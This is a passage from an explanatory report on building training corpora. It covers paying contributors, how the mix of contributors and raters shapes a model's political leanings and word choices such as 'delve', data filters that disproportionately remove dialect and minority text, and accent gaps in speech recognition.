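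Results from blood services are much more favourable to rewards. Lacetera, Macis and Slonim (2012), in *Will There Be Blood?*, studied nearly 14,000 American Red Cross blood drives and ran a field experiment with gift cards. More valuable rewards brought in more donors, and the share whom staff turned away as ineligible did not rise. But a good part of the increase came from people who would otherwise have gone to a nearby drive without a reward. In their review of field studies a year later, 18 of the 19 rewards tested had increased donations.

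The Swedish and American results are compatible. The Swedish students were offered cash while deciding whether to become donors at all. The Red Cross mostly dealt with people who already gave blood, and it offered gift cards and other items that could be seen as a thank-you. Together, the studies suggest that payment can displace goodwill, but usually doesn't when the reward is worth having and looks like thanks.

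### Paid and unpaid work online

Unlike blood donations, online contributions are easy to repeat, so payment can affect how much each person does as well as who takes part. In *Financial Incentives and the Performance of Crowds*, Mason and Watts (2009) varied the pay for small tasks on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Better-paid workers did more tasks but were no more accurate.

In *Motivation of User-Generated Content* (2017), Sun, Dong and McIntyre studied a shopping community that began to pay its members small sums for product reviews. Members with few friends on the site then wrote 1,400% more reviews, while those with many friends wrote 90% fewer. The total fell because the well-connected members had been the most active reviewers. The study covered one company and had no random assignment, and a rise of 1,400% is easier from a low starting point. But the pattern is close to what Titmuss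 feared, and people who run a volunteer corpus that depends on a few dozen committed contributors have good reason to worry about it.

A steward who watched only the total could miss such a change. Suppose volunteers give a project 1,000 hours of recordings a year, and it then starts to pay everyone $5 an hour and gets 1,200 hours. The volunteers might have given as much as before while newcomers added 200 hours. Or the volunteers might have halved their contribution while newcomers added 700 hours. Both cases cost $6,000, or $30 for each additional hour, but in the second, newcomers recorded most of the corpus. The project would have to track its earlier volunteers separately to find out which had happened.

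Titmuss's concern about quality applies more strongly to a text corpus than it now does to blood, because laboratories can test blood for hepatitis but nobody can reliably test whether a person wrote a text. OpenAssistant banned people for pasting in ChatGPT answers when they could gain only points, and money would give more people a reason to cheat. Speech is somewhat safer for now, since listeners can at least check that a recording matches the sentence the speaker was given.

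### When to pay

Free labour is worth a lot to a popular project. At $12 an hour, the work that volunteers did for the seven Zooniverse projects in their first 180 days would have cost about $1.55 million. Sauermann and Franzoni found that the value ranged from $22,717 for the least popular project to $654,130 for Planet Hunters. Running a volunteer project also costs money, so a steward with an unexciting task might find it cheaper to hire people.

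Payment makes the most sense when volunteers avoid the work or when some groups don't volunteer. OpenAssistant didn't need to pay for opening questions, but it could have paid for careful answers in languages with few volunteers. Karya's paid workers, mostly young women in India, are very different from the young men who answered OpenAssistant's survey. The countries and tasks also differ, so pay can't explain the whole contrast, but people who need to earn a living can't volunteer many hours.

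Payment also affects who contributes. A low rate attracts people with few better options, and a task that needs a smartphone and a bank account excludes people without them. Paying everyone the same rate would probably not bring many older Pashto speakers to Common Voice, because most of the money would go to the young people who already record the most. A steward could instead set aside paid places for speakers over 60.

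The young volunteers might then ask why they aren't paid for their recordings. This question would be easier to answer if the older speakers were paid for something extra, such as travelling to a recording session where someone helps them with the equipment.

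## How the mix of contributors shapes a model's values

Reserving paid places for older Pashto speakers would change whose voices are in a speech collection. Reserving places for particular groups among the people who write example answers or rate replies could change a chatbot's answers about immigration or religion. Researchers can measure this effect by training models on datasets that are identical except for whose opinions they contain. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports a large experiment of this kind.

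### Two groups in eleven proportions

Liu and colleagues started with multiple-choice questions from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. They compared Democrats with Republicans, college graduates with people who had a high school education or less, and evangelical Protestants with everyone else. For each pair, they kept only questions on which the two groups' most common answers differed.

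They reworded half of these questions in 25 ways each for use in training corpora and held back the other half. For each pair of groups, they made eleven corpora that differed only in the share of examples giving the first group's answer, which rose from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points. The remaining examples gave the other group's answer.

The researchers then trained three small base models (models with pretraining but no post-training): Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and OLMo-2-7B. Training always began with example answers. Sometimes they added comparisons through DPO, which makes the preferred of two answers more likely. Sometimes they added rewards through GRPO, in which the model writes several answers and training favours those that match a target. When there were several stages, only the last one used the uneven mix.

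To measure the result, let n₁ be the number of test questions on which the model gives group 1's most common answer, and n₂ the number on which it gives group 2's. The agreement score is

Agr = n₁ / (n₁ + n₂)

A score of 0.5 means the model sides with each group equally often. Amplification is how much further the model leans than its corpus does. If group 1 supplied a share p of the corpus, amplification is Agr − p when p is above one half, and p − Agr when it is below.

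Suppose 70% of a corpus reflects group 1's opinions. The trained model answers 200 questions, giving group 1's answer to 170, group 2's to 20 and some other answer to 10. Its agreement score is 170/190, or 0.89, and its amplification is 0.89 − 0.70 = 0.19. Group 2 supplied 30% of the examples, but only about 11% of the 190 answers that match either group are group 2's.

The real models often behaved like this invented one. The table gives amplification in percentage points, averaged over the three models, the three pairs of groups and the eight uneven mixes from 10% to 90%.

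| Training | Questions covered by the corpus | New questions |
|---|---|---|
| Examples only | +15 | −5 |
| Examples, then comparisons | +17 | −7 |
| Examples, then rewards | +9 | −8 |
| Examples, comparisons, then rewards | +4 | −10 |
| Examples, rewards, then comparisons | +13 | −9 |

The highest possible average is 25 points, which a model would reach by always giving the larger group's answer. Training on examples alone produced an average of about three-fifths of that.

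A model that gives its likeliest answer to each question can turn a 70% majority into near unanimity, just as a forecaster who has to say "rain" or "dry" each morning, and knows that it rains on 70% of April days, will make the fewest mistakes by always saying "rain". Liu and colleagues checked how much this mattered by repeating the analysis with the probabilities that the models gave to every option. Amplification was smaller for all five kinds of training but did not disappear, so having to pick one answer explains only part of it. It also persisted when they mixed in general training data, and when they started from models that had already been through post-training.

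### Questions the corpus left out

No developer can foresee everything people will ask, so the questions that Liu and colleagues held back are in some ways a more realistic test. On these questions, the models still leaned towards the group that dominated the corpus, but usually less than the corpus did, which is why the last column of the table is negative. If 80% of a corpus came from the larger group and the model trained on it agreed with that group on 70% of new questions, the model would score −10 but still clearly favour that group.

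As a group's share of the corpus rose from 30% to 70%, the model's agreement with that group on new questions also rose, but more lopsided mixes made little further difference.

How much of the corpora's imbalance carried over to the models depended on the groups. On average, the eleven corpora were 27 points from an even split. The models were 19 to 26 points from even on new questions that divide Democrats and Republicans, but only 9 to 14 points on new questions that divide people by education. Political opinions tend to go together, so a model that has learned one party's answer about guns may be able to guess that party's answer about taxes. Graduates probably don't share an equally consistent set of opinions.

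Balanced corpora didn't always produce balanced models. After two stages of training on equal shares from each side, one Qwen model agreed with evangelical Protestants on only 29% of the new questions where it matched either side. Some of that imbalance could be chance, since there were 52 new questions about religion.

Liu and colleagues also trained models to write out their reasoning before answering. The models' agreement with each group then roughly matched that group's share of the corpus, so a group with a 70% share got about 70% agreement on the questions the corpus covered. This removed most of the amplification, but the model still favoured the larger group. Another AI model had written the reasoning for the examples and comparisons after being told which answer to defend, so explanations from real contributors might have a different effect.

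### Removing a lean

A developer who finds that a model favours one group may try to correct it with more training. Liu and colleagues tried this on eleven Llama models whose agreement with Democrats ranged from 0 to 0.99.

Further training on example answers brought models back to even, however strong their lean, when each party supplied between 40% and 60% of the answers. Training on comparisons worked less well. A balanced set left models close to where they had started, and those with extreme leans needed a clear majority of answers from the opposing party.

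Training that combined comparisons with rewards was the hardest to correct. Some models never returned to an even balance, whatever mix was used in the last stage. Across the three base models, this happened in 17 of 33 cases when rewards came last and in 10 of 33 when comparisons came last.

The way rewards work may explain why. The model writes eight answers to a question, and training makes an answer more likely if it scores above the average of the eight. If the model already gives the Democratic answer every time, all eight get the same score and training changes nothing. The Republican answer never earns a reward because the model never writes it.

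Examples alone, or examples followed by comparisons, give the developer the most predictable corrections but also some of the strongest amplification.

A corrected model can also keep traces of its earlier lean. Liu and colleagues took models that sided with Democrats after two stages of training and halved the changes that the second stage had made. In models whose first stage had leaned Republican, 59% of the answers that had matched the Democrats' switched to the Republicans', compared with 1% in models whose first stage had leaned Democratic. Two models with the same published score could therefore respond very differently to a later adjustment.

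A model can also pick up some of another model's political leanings by training on its answers, even its answers to mathematics problems. Developers often train a small "student" model on the answers of a larger "teacher". Liu and colleagues had teachers with opposite leanings answer common-sense puzzles, exam questions and school mathematics problems, and trained students on those answers. In every combination they tried, the students differed from each other in the same direction as their teachers, although the training data contained no survey questions.

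### When raters disagree

Survey answers can stand in for the ratings that developers usually collect, but they are tidier. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) collected actual ratings for *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*. They paid 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to judge chatbot responses to prompts about gender. Each person scored five responses for toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities. People who rated the same response gave it different scores about 85% of the time.

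Some judgments differed by group. Men found the responses less toxic than women did. Conservative participants found them more emotionally aware than liberal participants did, and Black participants found them more emotionally aware than white participants did.

Ali and colleagues trained seven models on equal numbers of ratings from contrasting groups. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored about 5 percentage points higher for emotional awareness than models trained on conservatives' ratings. Models trained on White participants' ratings outscored those trained on Black participants' ratings by a similar margin. Models trained on women's ratings scored 3.5 points lower for toxicity than those trained on men's.

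Another AI model, GPT-4o-mini, did this scoring and agreed with human experts 85% of the time. Its scores don't establish that one group's ratings made a model behave better. Conservative raters might find nothing lacking in the model trained on their ratings, since they had judged the original responses more favourably.

How disagreement was handled had a larger effect than the choice of group. Suppose three people rate a response's toxicity from 1 to 5 and give it 2, 2 and 5. A majority vote records 2, which loses the view of the person who found it very toxic. Averaging gives 3. A rule that requires full agreement discards the response. Ali and colleagues compared five ways of handling such ratings.

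| What the researchers did with the ratings | Fall in toxicity, in points |
|---|---|
| Kept them all | 24.2 |
| Averaged them | 22.9 |
| Took the majority's rating | 15.8 |
| Used only the first person's rating | 14.6 |
| Kept only responses on which everyone agreed | 3.9 |

Keeping every rating may have worked well partly because it gives the model more data. But averaging worked almost as well with only one rating per response, so the amount of data alone can't explain why the majority vote did worse. The amount of data better explains the last row, because requiring full agreement would have left only about 260 of the 1,761 responses.

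The rating scale and training method also mattered. A five-point scale reduced toxicity by 4.4 points more than a two-point one, a gap about as large as the differences between groups. When Ali and colleagues trained for low toxicity and emotional awareness together, training on comparisons cut toxicity by 15.9 points, while training on rewards cut it by 2. A developer who recruits raters carefully but then reduces their answers to a majority vote may lose more than the recruitment gained.

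### Choosing one model for everyone

Contributors can also influence other people's AI more directly, by choosing which finished model everyone will use. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues simulated such choices in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024). In late 2023, they had 1,500 people born in 75 countries talk to 21 chatbots and rate the replies. Those chatbots are long out of date, but the experiment on who gets to choose is still useful.

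Kirk and colleagues drew a random group from their American participants, found the chatbot that the group rated highest, and calculated how well it would suit everyone else. They repeated this many times with groups of different sizes and makeup. Groups of 10 picked poor chatbots more often than groups of 100 did. Chatbots chosen by groups of 100 men suited Americans as a whole less well than those chosen by representative groups of 100.

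When 100 white participants chose, the average rating across the whole population was slightly better than when a representative group chose, but non-white participants were worse off. An average can easily rise even when some people lose. For example, if 75 people each gain two points and 25 each lose four, the average rises by half a point.

Even the most popular chatbot was not most people's first choice. American participants picked it over three others at most 45% of the time, compared with about 25% if they had picked at random. Preferences also varied by region. Mistral-7B ranked seven places higher among participants in Africa than it did overall.

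Contributors can share a model more easily when they want it to learn different things than when they want it to learn opposite things. In *Conscious Data Contribution via Community-Driven Chain-of-Thought Distillation*, Libon, Bhange and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when communities pool their data. They used four sets of test questions as stand-ins for communities, including one on mathematics and one on common sense, and trained a small model on a larger model's answers to them. Every community got more accurate results on its own questions when it joined with another, and mathematics gained the most.

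These gains are weak evidence about values. One person's science question doesn't make another person's mathematics question wrong, but two groups that disagree about abortion can't both get the answer they want when a model gives only one.

### What raters get to choose between

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) studied when models acquire their positions during post-training. At intervals during training, they asked Llama and Qwen models 550 questions on topics such as immigration and abortion. GPT-4o classified each reply as supportive, neutral or opposed.

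Training on example answers changed the models early and strongly. A small Llama model trained on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, became 38 points more likely to give neutral replies about immigration. When the same model was trained on Alpaca instead, a set of machine-written instructions and answers, it became 15 points more likely to give supportive replies.

We can't learn much about human contributors' opinions from either result. People wrote the questions in WildChat, but the answers came from GPT-3.5, which was known for avoiding opinions. A person who only types questions into a chatbot may therefore have little effect on the positions a later chatbot takes, even if a developer trains it on the whole conversation. OpenAssistant's volunteers also wrote the chatbot's side, so they had much more opportunity to pass on their views.

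Training on comparisons between answers usually changed the models' positions less. Bhatia and colleagues examined two popular preference datasets and found that the preferred and rejected answers mostly took similar positions and differed in style, tone or length. A rater choosing between two polite, neutral replies about abortion can't express a view on abortion through that choice.

Standard comparisons raised supportive replies about climate change by 20 points with one training method and 27 with another, so Bhatia and colleagues' description of their effect as minimal to none is a little too strong. The effect was much clearer when they made 9,453 pairs in which one answer supported a position and the other opposed it. When the supportive answers counted as the better ones, DPO raised the Llama model's support for immigration by 53 points. When the labels were reversed, the model moved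 only part of the way towards opposition. A different method, PPO, hardly moved it in either direction.

This fits the results from Liu and colleagues, who always compared one group's answer with the other's. Raters can shape a model's values if the answers they see differ in values, and the developer usually chooses those answers.

### What the base model brings

Developers also choose the base model, and with it whatever that model learned in pretraining. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested ten reward models, which are models trained on preference data to score another model's answers. Each was built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma.

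The researchers had the reward models score every possible one-word answer to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is. The Gemma-based models favoured words about relationships, such as "love", while the Llama-based models gave relatively higher scores to words about individual freedom and achievement. Relationship words also did well with the Llama-based models, so the difference was one of degree. Among the ten highest-scoring words, the Gemma-based models had on average five about relationships and none about achievement, while the Llama-based models had 3.7 about relationships and 2.3 about achievement.

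Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models on identical preference data and found that the difference persisted. It was already present in the base models, before any post-training. The same raters can therefore produce models with different values if the developer starts from a different base model. One-word answers are very different from advice, though, and Llama and Gemma differ in too many ways to tell which part of their pretraining is responsible.

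A better-controlled test would be to pretrain several models on corpora that differ in only one way. Researchers have begun to run such tests, but they have varied what the text says rather than who wrote it.

- For *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), researchers changed the text about AI in the pretraining corpus. Models whose corpora contained positive accounts of AI behaved better than the others, even after all of them had gone through the same post-training on about two million conversations.
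- In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), some models learned a desired character from the very start of pretraining. They kept their lead on tests of values when the researchers varied the share of safety examples in post-training from 0% to 60%. Later training on chemistry texts weakened the values of all the models, but mixing in 5% safety data restored them.

These results don't necessarily conflict with the finding that example answers set a model's positions, because Bhatia and colleagues started from finished base models and didn't vary pretraining. They also measured opinions on public issues rather than on how an AI system should behave.

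*What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) compares the political leanings of sampled training text with the positions of the models trained on it, including Pythia, Falcon and OLMo. Because these models also differ in other ways, the comparison can't isolate the effect of the text.

Nobody seems to have pretrained otherwise identical models on text from different mixes of contributors. The experiment would be expensive, and scraped text rarely comes with reliable information about who wrote it. A corpus of knowingly given text, with some facts about each writer, would therefore make the experiment much easier.

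The people who assemble a dataset might also influence a model. Das, Guha and Semaan (2025), in *How do datasets, developers, and models affect biases in a low-resourced language?*, looked for this influence in Bengali. They trained two base models on each of 19 datasets to judge whether a sentence is positive or negative, then tested the 38 resulting models on sentences that indicated different genders, religions or nationalities, often with otherwise identical wording.

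Of these models, 61% scored male sentences higher and 24% scored female ones higher. The split was the same for religion, with 61% scoring Muslim sentences higher and 24% Hindu ones. For nationality, 50% scored Bangladeshi sentences higher and 26% Indian ones. Das and colleagues found no statistically significant link between a dataset developer's identity and the direction of a model's bias (the p-values were 0.77 for gender, 0.27 for religion and 1.0 for nationality), although most of the developers who described their identity were Muslim men from Bangladesh.

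This is weak evidence that no link exists. Das and colleagues had information about the developers of only 12 datasets, and those developers were too similar for a good comparison. Many had also gathered other people's words from social media and news sites, so the developers' identities are a poor guide to whose opinions the data contained. The base model had a clearer effect. Two datasets led to a bias towards female sentences with a multilingual base model and towards male sentences with a specifically Bengali one.

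### People and the groups they belong to

The corpora that Liu and colleagues built represent each group by its most common answer, although members of real groups disagree. If 52% of Democrats and 48% of Republicans support a policy, their most common answers are opposites, even though the parties hardly differ. Many of the survey questions were like this. One group also combines Catholics, Muslims and atheists, because it includes everyone who isn't an evangelical Protestant.

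Raters from the same group disagree a great deal. Ali and colleagues measured this with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance. Within each group, alpha for toxicity ratings was between 0.33 and 0.44.

The mix of opinions in a corpus will usually be less lopsided than the mix of people who wrote it. Suppose 60% of men and 40% of women would write an answer in favour of some policy. If 89% of the writers were men, as in OpenAssistant's survey, 57.8% of the answers would favour it (0.89 × 60 + 0.11 × 40). With equal numbers of men and women, the figure would be 50%, only about eight points lower.

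Those eight points could still matter if the model amplifies them, because a model that gives its most likely answer might now support the policy nearly every time someone asks. The same imbalance would make little difference to answers about knee surgery, on which men and women have no reason to disagree. To find out whether its volunteers are distorting a model, a steward should therefore count the volunteers in each group and measure how much the groups' answers differ.

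### Correcting the mix

One remedy is to recruit a better sample, and Kirk and colleagues' results favour large, representative groups over small or narrow ones. But a representative corpus doesn't guarantee a representative model. Suppose the group that supplied 30% of the corpus in the invented case above also made up 30% of the population. The steward would have recruited it fairly, yet the model would still give the group's answer on only about 11% of the questions where it took a side.

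Giving the two groups equal shares of the training data would help, although members of the larger group could object that each of them then counts for less. That objection is stronger for a model that predicts public opinion, which ought to match the population, than for one that advises everybody, where there is more reason to avoid favoring one group.

Even an agreement score of 0.5 can mislead. A model could give the Democratic answer to every question about guns and the Republican answer to every question about taxes. Developers should report scores by topic so that people can see such differences.

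Weighting removed much of the bias in UK Biobank's data, and it is cheaper than recruiting again. If a corpus has 70 answers from one group and 30 from another, giving the groups equal weight means counting each of the 30 as 2.33 answers. The 100 answers would then be about as informative as 84 equally weighted ones.

A bigger problem arises when a few people wrote most of the smaller group's answers, as often happens in volunteer projects. If three people had each written ten of the 30 answers, each would now account for a sixth of the whole corpus. The steward could limit how much any one person counts, but would then have to accept some imbalance or find more writers. Some contributors will also have good reasons not to state their politics or religion.

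Recording disagreement has fewer drawbacks. A steward can store each rating with a code for the person who gave it, as Kirk and colleagues did, and let developers average the ratings if they wish. Nobody can recover the individual ratings from a majority vote. They are worth keeping only if they reflect real differences, so whoever prepares the comparisons should include answers that take different positions.

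A model can also avoid giving a single answer. Ali and colleagues discuss earlier proposals for models that offer several reasonable responses, or that answer from a perspective the user has chosen. Such a model would suit a question about abortion. It would be less useful to a forum that needs a single decision on whether to remove a comment.

Liu and colleagues' results are a good reason for developers to measure agreement after each stage of training, on both new and familiar questions, whichever remedy they use. Developers who train on another model's answers should do the same, even if those answers are about arithmetic.

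A community that supplies only 5% of a general corpus is unlikely to change the model's answers where it disagrees with everyone else. It may do better to train a separate version of a downloadable model on its own examples. Liu and colleagues needed only 2,500 examples on party differences, made from 100 questions, to greatly shift the lean of their small models, and a second round of examples worked whichever way the models leaned before. A hundred people could write that many at 25 answers each. It would make sense for them to start with the questions they care about most, since the effect on other questions would probably be weaker.

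## How contributors and filters shape a model's style

Contributors can affect how a model writes, how well it understands speech and which opinions it gives. The best-studied example is its choice of words. Between 2020 and 2024, "delves" became almost 70 times as common in the abstracts of biomedical papers, probably because scientists had begun to write with ChatGPT. A popular explanation for ChatGPT's overuse of the word is that African workers rated the model's answers, and the word is supposedly more common in their English.

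### The search for the source of "delve"

In *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, Juzek and Ward (2024) searched 26.7 million abstracts for words that had spread suddenly. They excluded words with an obvious reason to spread, such as "omicron", and kept 50 without one. They then had ChatGPT-3.5 write almost 10,000 abstracts from summaries of older ones. The model used 21 of the 50 words more often than the original authors had.

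"Delves" appeared 183 times per million words in the model's abstracts, but at most about three times per million in any of four other collections, which included news and Wikipedia. This suggests that the model was not just repeating the text it learned from.

Juzek and Ward tested whether the network's design was responsible by comparing two versions of Meta's Llama 2, one with post-training and one without. They measured per-word entropy, which is lower when a model predicts a text better. The version without post-training predicted human and ChatGPT abstracts about equally well (1.62 and 1.63). The version with post-training predicted ChatGPT's abstracts better than human ones (0.89 against 1.05). Both versions have the same design, so the difference suggests that post-training was responsible.

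They also asked people in India to choose between abstracts with and without the 21 words, but the result was inconclusive. Participants tended to reject abstracts with "delve" in the first sentence, perhaps because they already associated the word with ChatGPT.

In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025), Juzek and Ward had two versions of a Llama model, one with post-training and one without, continue about 9,850 half-finished abstracts. "Nuanced" appeared 0.6 times per million words without post-training and 51 times with it, while "underscore" rose from 4 to 125.

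Juzek and Ward then tested whether people prefer the overused words. They had the post-trained model write many versions of the same abstracts and picked 30 pairs of similar length in which one version had far more of these words. They left out "delve" and other notorious examples. They recruited 400 people, 90% in Africa and the rest in Southeast Asia, because companies often hire raters in poorer countries. After they excluded careless participants, 52.4% of the remaining 4,039 choices favoured the version with more of the overused words.

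Juzek and Ward think that training turns many small preferences like this one into a strong habit, but they did not test this by training a model on the choices. The word "nuanced" also fits their account badly. Its use had risen more than any other word's, yet people chose the version containing it only 46.6% of the time.

People who write example answers may shape a model's style as much as raters do. For *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 models to "pick a word", and 46% of the answers were "serendipity". OLMo 3.1 32B, an open model whose developers published a copy after each stage of training, never gave that answer before post-training. It did so 14% of the time after training on example answers, 7% after comparisons and 2% after rewards. Across Parikh's 96 questions, training on example answers usually moved models furthest towards other models' answers. One-word answers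 are very different from prose, but these results cast doubt on Juzek and Ward's assumption that examples play no part in word overuse.

Chatbots also overuse whole constructions, such as "it's not X, it's Y". *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026) attributes this mainly to human ratings but acknowledges that the link is an inference. In Mandarin, *Not X, but When* (2026) found 2.4 to 8.7 uses of a similar construction per 10,000 characters in commercial models, compared with 0.9 in human writing. Ten of the twelve open models it tested used the construction less than people do, so training on human text doesn't necessarily lead to overuse.

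### Does African English explain it?

The journalist Alex Hern wrote in *The Guardian* in 2024 that "delve" is much more common in Nigerian business English than in British or American English. The preferences of Juzek and Ward's mostly African participants are consistent with this, but nobody gave the same pairs to British or American raters. Juzek and Ward leave open whether the cause is the raters' background, such as their age or dialect, or the task itself. Raters from any country may treat impressive words as a sign of quality when they skim unfamiliar text.

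Evidence about how people use the words doesn't support Hern. In their earlier study, Juzek and Ward found no national variety of English in which the 21 words were especially common. That test was weak because most of the samples had only about a million words, so a rare word might appear once or not at all. In *AI systems and the reproduction of (standard) language ideologies in World Englishes*, Ugwuanyi (2026) used a larger collection of news and found that "delve into" was most frequent in places such as Malaysia, Hong Kong and India. Neither Nigeria nor Ghana was near the top. News is not business English, though, and the collection includes articles written since ChatGPT appeared.

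The same habits appear in other languages. Juzek (2026), in *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, had a GPT-4.1 model complete news sentences and found that it overused verbs meaning "emphasize" in 24 languages. Nigerian usage is unlikely to explain the overuse of a Czech or Finnish verb, but it could if preferences learned from mostly English feedback carry over to other languages, as Juzek suggests they may.

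Researchers could test the claim by showing the same pairs to raters in Nigeria, India and Britain and giving half of each group a short time limit. If haste causes the preference, the time limit should strengthen it in all three countries, whereas if dialect is the cause, raters without a time limit should still differ by country.

When the investor Paul Graham wrote that the word "delve" in an email showed that ChatGPT had written it, Nigerians and others replied that they had learned such words at school, and that foreign students are already suspected of cheating. A steward who screened contributions for words like "delve" would risk rejecting these people's own writing.

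### What filters remove

Before pretraining, developers run filters, which are programs that discard unwanted text. Some filters discard any page containing a word on a list. Others score each page for "toxicity" or "quality" and discard pages with bad scores.

*Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 scoring filters on web pages in African American Language, a variety of English that many Black Americans speak, and on pages in mainstream English. Thirteen of the filters were more likely to remove the pages in African American Language.

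Word lists can have a similar effect. Deas and colleagues counted pages in C4, a web corpus, with and without its banned-word list. The list removed about 8% of all pages but 37% of the pages an automatic classifier had labelled as African American Language. The classifier makes many mistakes, so these figures are rough. Suppose an archive had 10,000 letters, 1,000 of them in this variety. Filtering at the same rates would cut the variety's share from 10% to about 7%, even though every writer had agreed to take part.

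The texts that remain after filtering can misrepresent the variety. Deas and colleagues had native speakers examine a sample from the filtered C4. These speakers judged that 51% of the texts with recognisable features of the variety were unlikely to be by a native speaker, and some came from companies imitating it in advertisements. A model that learns from such imitations may produce a caricature. Ugwuanyi describes how ChatGPT-4 relied heavily on Nigerian Pidgin, a different language, when asked to rewrite an academic abstract in Nigerian English.

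Most of the 16 filters were more likely to keep transcripts of real conversations than song lyrics or social media posts, but few such transcripts are available online. A corpus of willingly given speech could provide more.

*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) audited four filters on sentences from Common Crawl. For each group, the table gives the percentage of sentences mentioning it that each filter flagged for removal.

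| Filter | Cisgender people | Transgender people | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of sexual words (Shutterstock) | 48.5 | 76.8 | 47.3 | 61.4 |
| List of slurs (Hatebase) | 5.7 | 3.5 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Toxicity score (Dolma) | 23.0 | 20.5 | 23.5 | 25.5 |
| Abuse score (HateBERT) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

The list of sexual words accounts for nearly all the difference between groups. It flagged 99.3% of the sentences mentioning Central Americans. Stranisci and colleagues conclude that all the filters flag marginalised groups too often, but their figures clearly support this only for that list.

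Stranisci and colleagues describe these as sentences that at least one filter had flagged, so the percentages would be much lower for ordinary web pages. The four rates for men add up to only 77%, though, so some sentences must have passed every filter, which makes that description uncertain. The audit also counts sentences about a group, which people outside the group may have written. Still, a filter like this could remove a mother's letter about her transgender son.

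Two linguistics students read 500 of the sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those the filters flagged. The sample deliberately included many sentences on which the automatic systems disagreed, so that figure isn't a general error rate. One sentence they would have kept described a drag queen as a stand-in for the late activist Sylvia Rivera.

### Whose speech a model understands

Word error rate is roughly the number of mistakes a speech recognition model makes per 100 words spoken. In *AfriSpeech-MultiBench* (2025), average rates were as low as 12% to 18% for Kenyan and Ugandan English, but many systems exceeded 25% for West and North African accents.

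Differences in speech recognition errors between accents within one country depend on the model. *Mind the Accent Gap* (2026) tested financial voice assistants with several groups of speakers, most of them British. One model got 22.2% of Scottish speakers' words wrong, and the error rates for its best and worst groups differed by 9.4 percentage points. For another model, the difference was 1.6 points. Further training narrowed a third model's gap from 2.3 points to 1.5 and reduced its overall error, so better results for one group didn't require worse results for everyone else.

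Adding speakers to the training data usually improves speech recognition, but adding only speakers of the accent in question may not. *PAREDA* (2026) presents a collection of research discussions among people with different accents. Training on it cut the error rate of the largest Whisper model from 15.4% to 4.9%. Some of that improvement may come from learning the technical vocabulary, because earlier training on GLOBE, another speech collection, had slightly raised the error rate. After further training on Indian speakers alone, the smallest model had an error rate of 12.6% on Indian speakers, compared with 11.9% after training on all the accents together.

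### When people write with a model

A model's style can also spread to its users. In *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email*, Sakai, Shoda and colleagues (2026) had 86 Japanese and 89 American employees write awkward emails to a boss, such as refusals. Each person wrote one email alone, one from a direct AI draft and one from an indirect, apologetic AI draft. The researchers counted apologies, polite requests and similar expressions per 100 words.

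Without AI, the Japanese emails had more of these expressions. Japanese participants used 3.7 fewer per 100 words with the direct draft than in their own emails, and Americans used 4.9 more with the apologetic draft. Drafts closer to a group's usual style changed its average by about half an expression or less.

The main reason is that participants kept most of the draft, which on average supplied more than 85% of the words in the final email. Sakai and colleagues chose drafts with very different styles, so an ordinary email assistant might have less effect. They analysed only people who had asked for both drafts, which excluded 36% of the Americans.

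Agarwal and colleagues (2025) had earlier tested suggestions that appear as a person types. According to Sakai and colleagues, Indian participants accepted 25% of the suggestions and Americans accepted 19%, and the Indians' writing moved towards American patterns. The email study suggests that non-Western styles can also influence writers, since an apologetic draft changed Americans' writing at least as much as a direct one changed the Japanese participants' writing.

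### How generated text dilutes a corpus

Text that people write with a model may later enter a training corpus. Juzek tracked the 20 words that GPT-4.1 overused most in each of 34 languages. These words were on average 15% more common in news from 2023 and 2024 than in news from 2020 and 2021, while comparison words became 4.5% less common. A steward therefore can't assume that recent writing is free of a chatbot's style, though the change doesn't prove that journalists were using AI.

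Developers also add generated text on purpose. According to *How Language Models Learn Taste* (2026), half of the preference data for OLMo 3 consists of answers from a large model paired with answers from a much smaller one. No judge compares the answers, so no contributor's taste enters the comparisons directly.

Parikh's results suggest how much such text could reduce variety. When asked to name a tree, the models answered "oak" 95% of the time, compared with 31% of people's first answers in an older American survey. If a corpus took 80% of its answers from people and 20% from models, about 44% would be "oak". With equal shares, 63% would be. A model trained on such a corpus might answer "oak" even more often than the corpus does, just as models often exaggerate majority opinions.

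These figures describe the corpus, not a trained model. No one seems to have varied the share of generated text and measured how much of the contributors' style survived. A steward could test this by training a small model at each of four shares (0%, 25%, 50% and 75%), keeping the total amount of text the same.

### What a corpus builder can control

For speech data, it makes sense to recruit people with many accents and report errors separately for each accent. For ratings, a steward should recruit people in several countries, give them enough time to read, and record where each rater lives so that others can check whether preferences differ by location.

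The instructions that contributors get probably also affect a model's style, although this appears to be untested. Common Voice volunteers read prepared sentences, so they contribute their accents but not their vocabulary. People asked for "a professional reply" may all write in much the same way. A steward could test this by asking half of the contributors to answer as they would talk to a neighbour, and comparing the results.

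A steward should test every filter on texts whose authors it knows, and compare how much the filter removes from each group of authors. A small archive can also have someone read everything the filter flags. If the filter flagged 8% of 10,000 letters, reading those 800 letters at three minutes each would take 40 hours.

Generated text needs a label so developers can leave it out or limit its share of the training data. Contributors should also say whether they used a chatbot.

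Some contributors may want a model to understand their dialect but not write in it, so it is also worth asking them which they prefer. Deas and colleagues cite a study in which African American users preferred chatbots that answered in mainstream English.

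## Can promises to contributors be kept after training?

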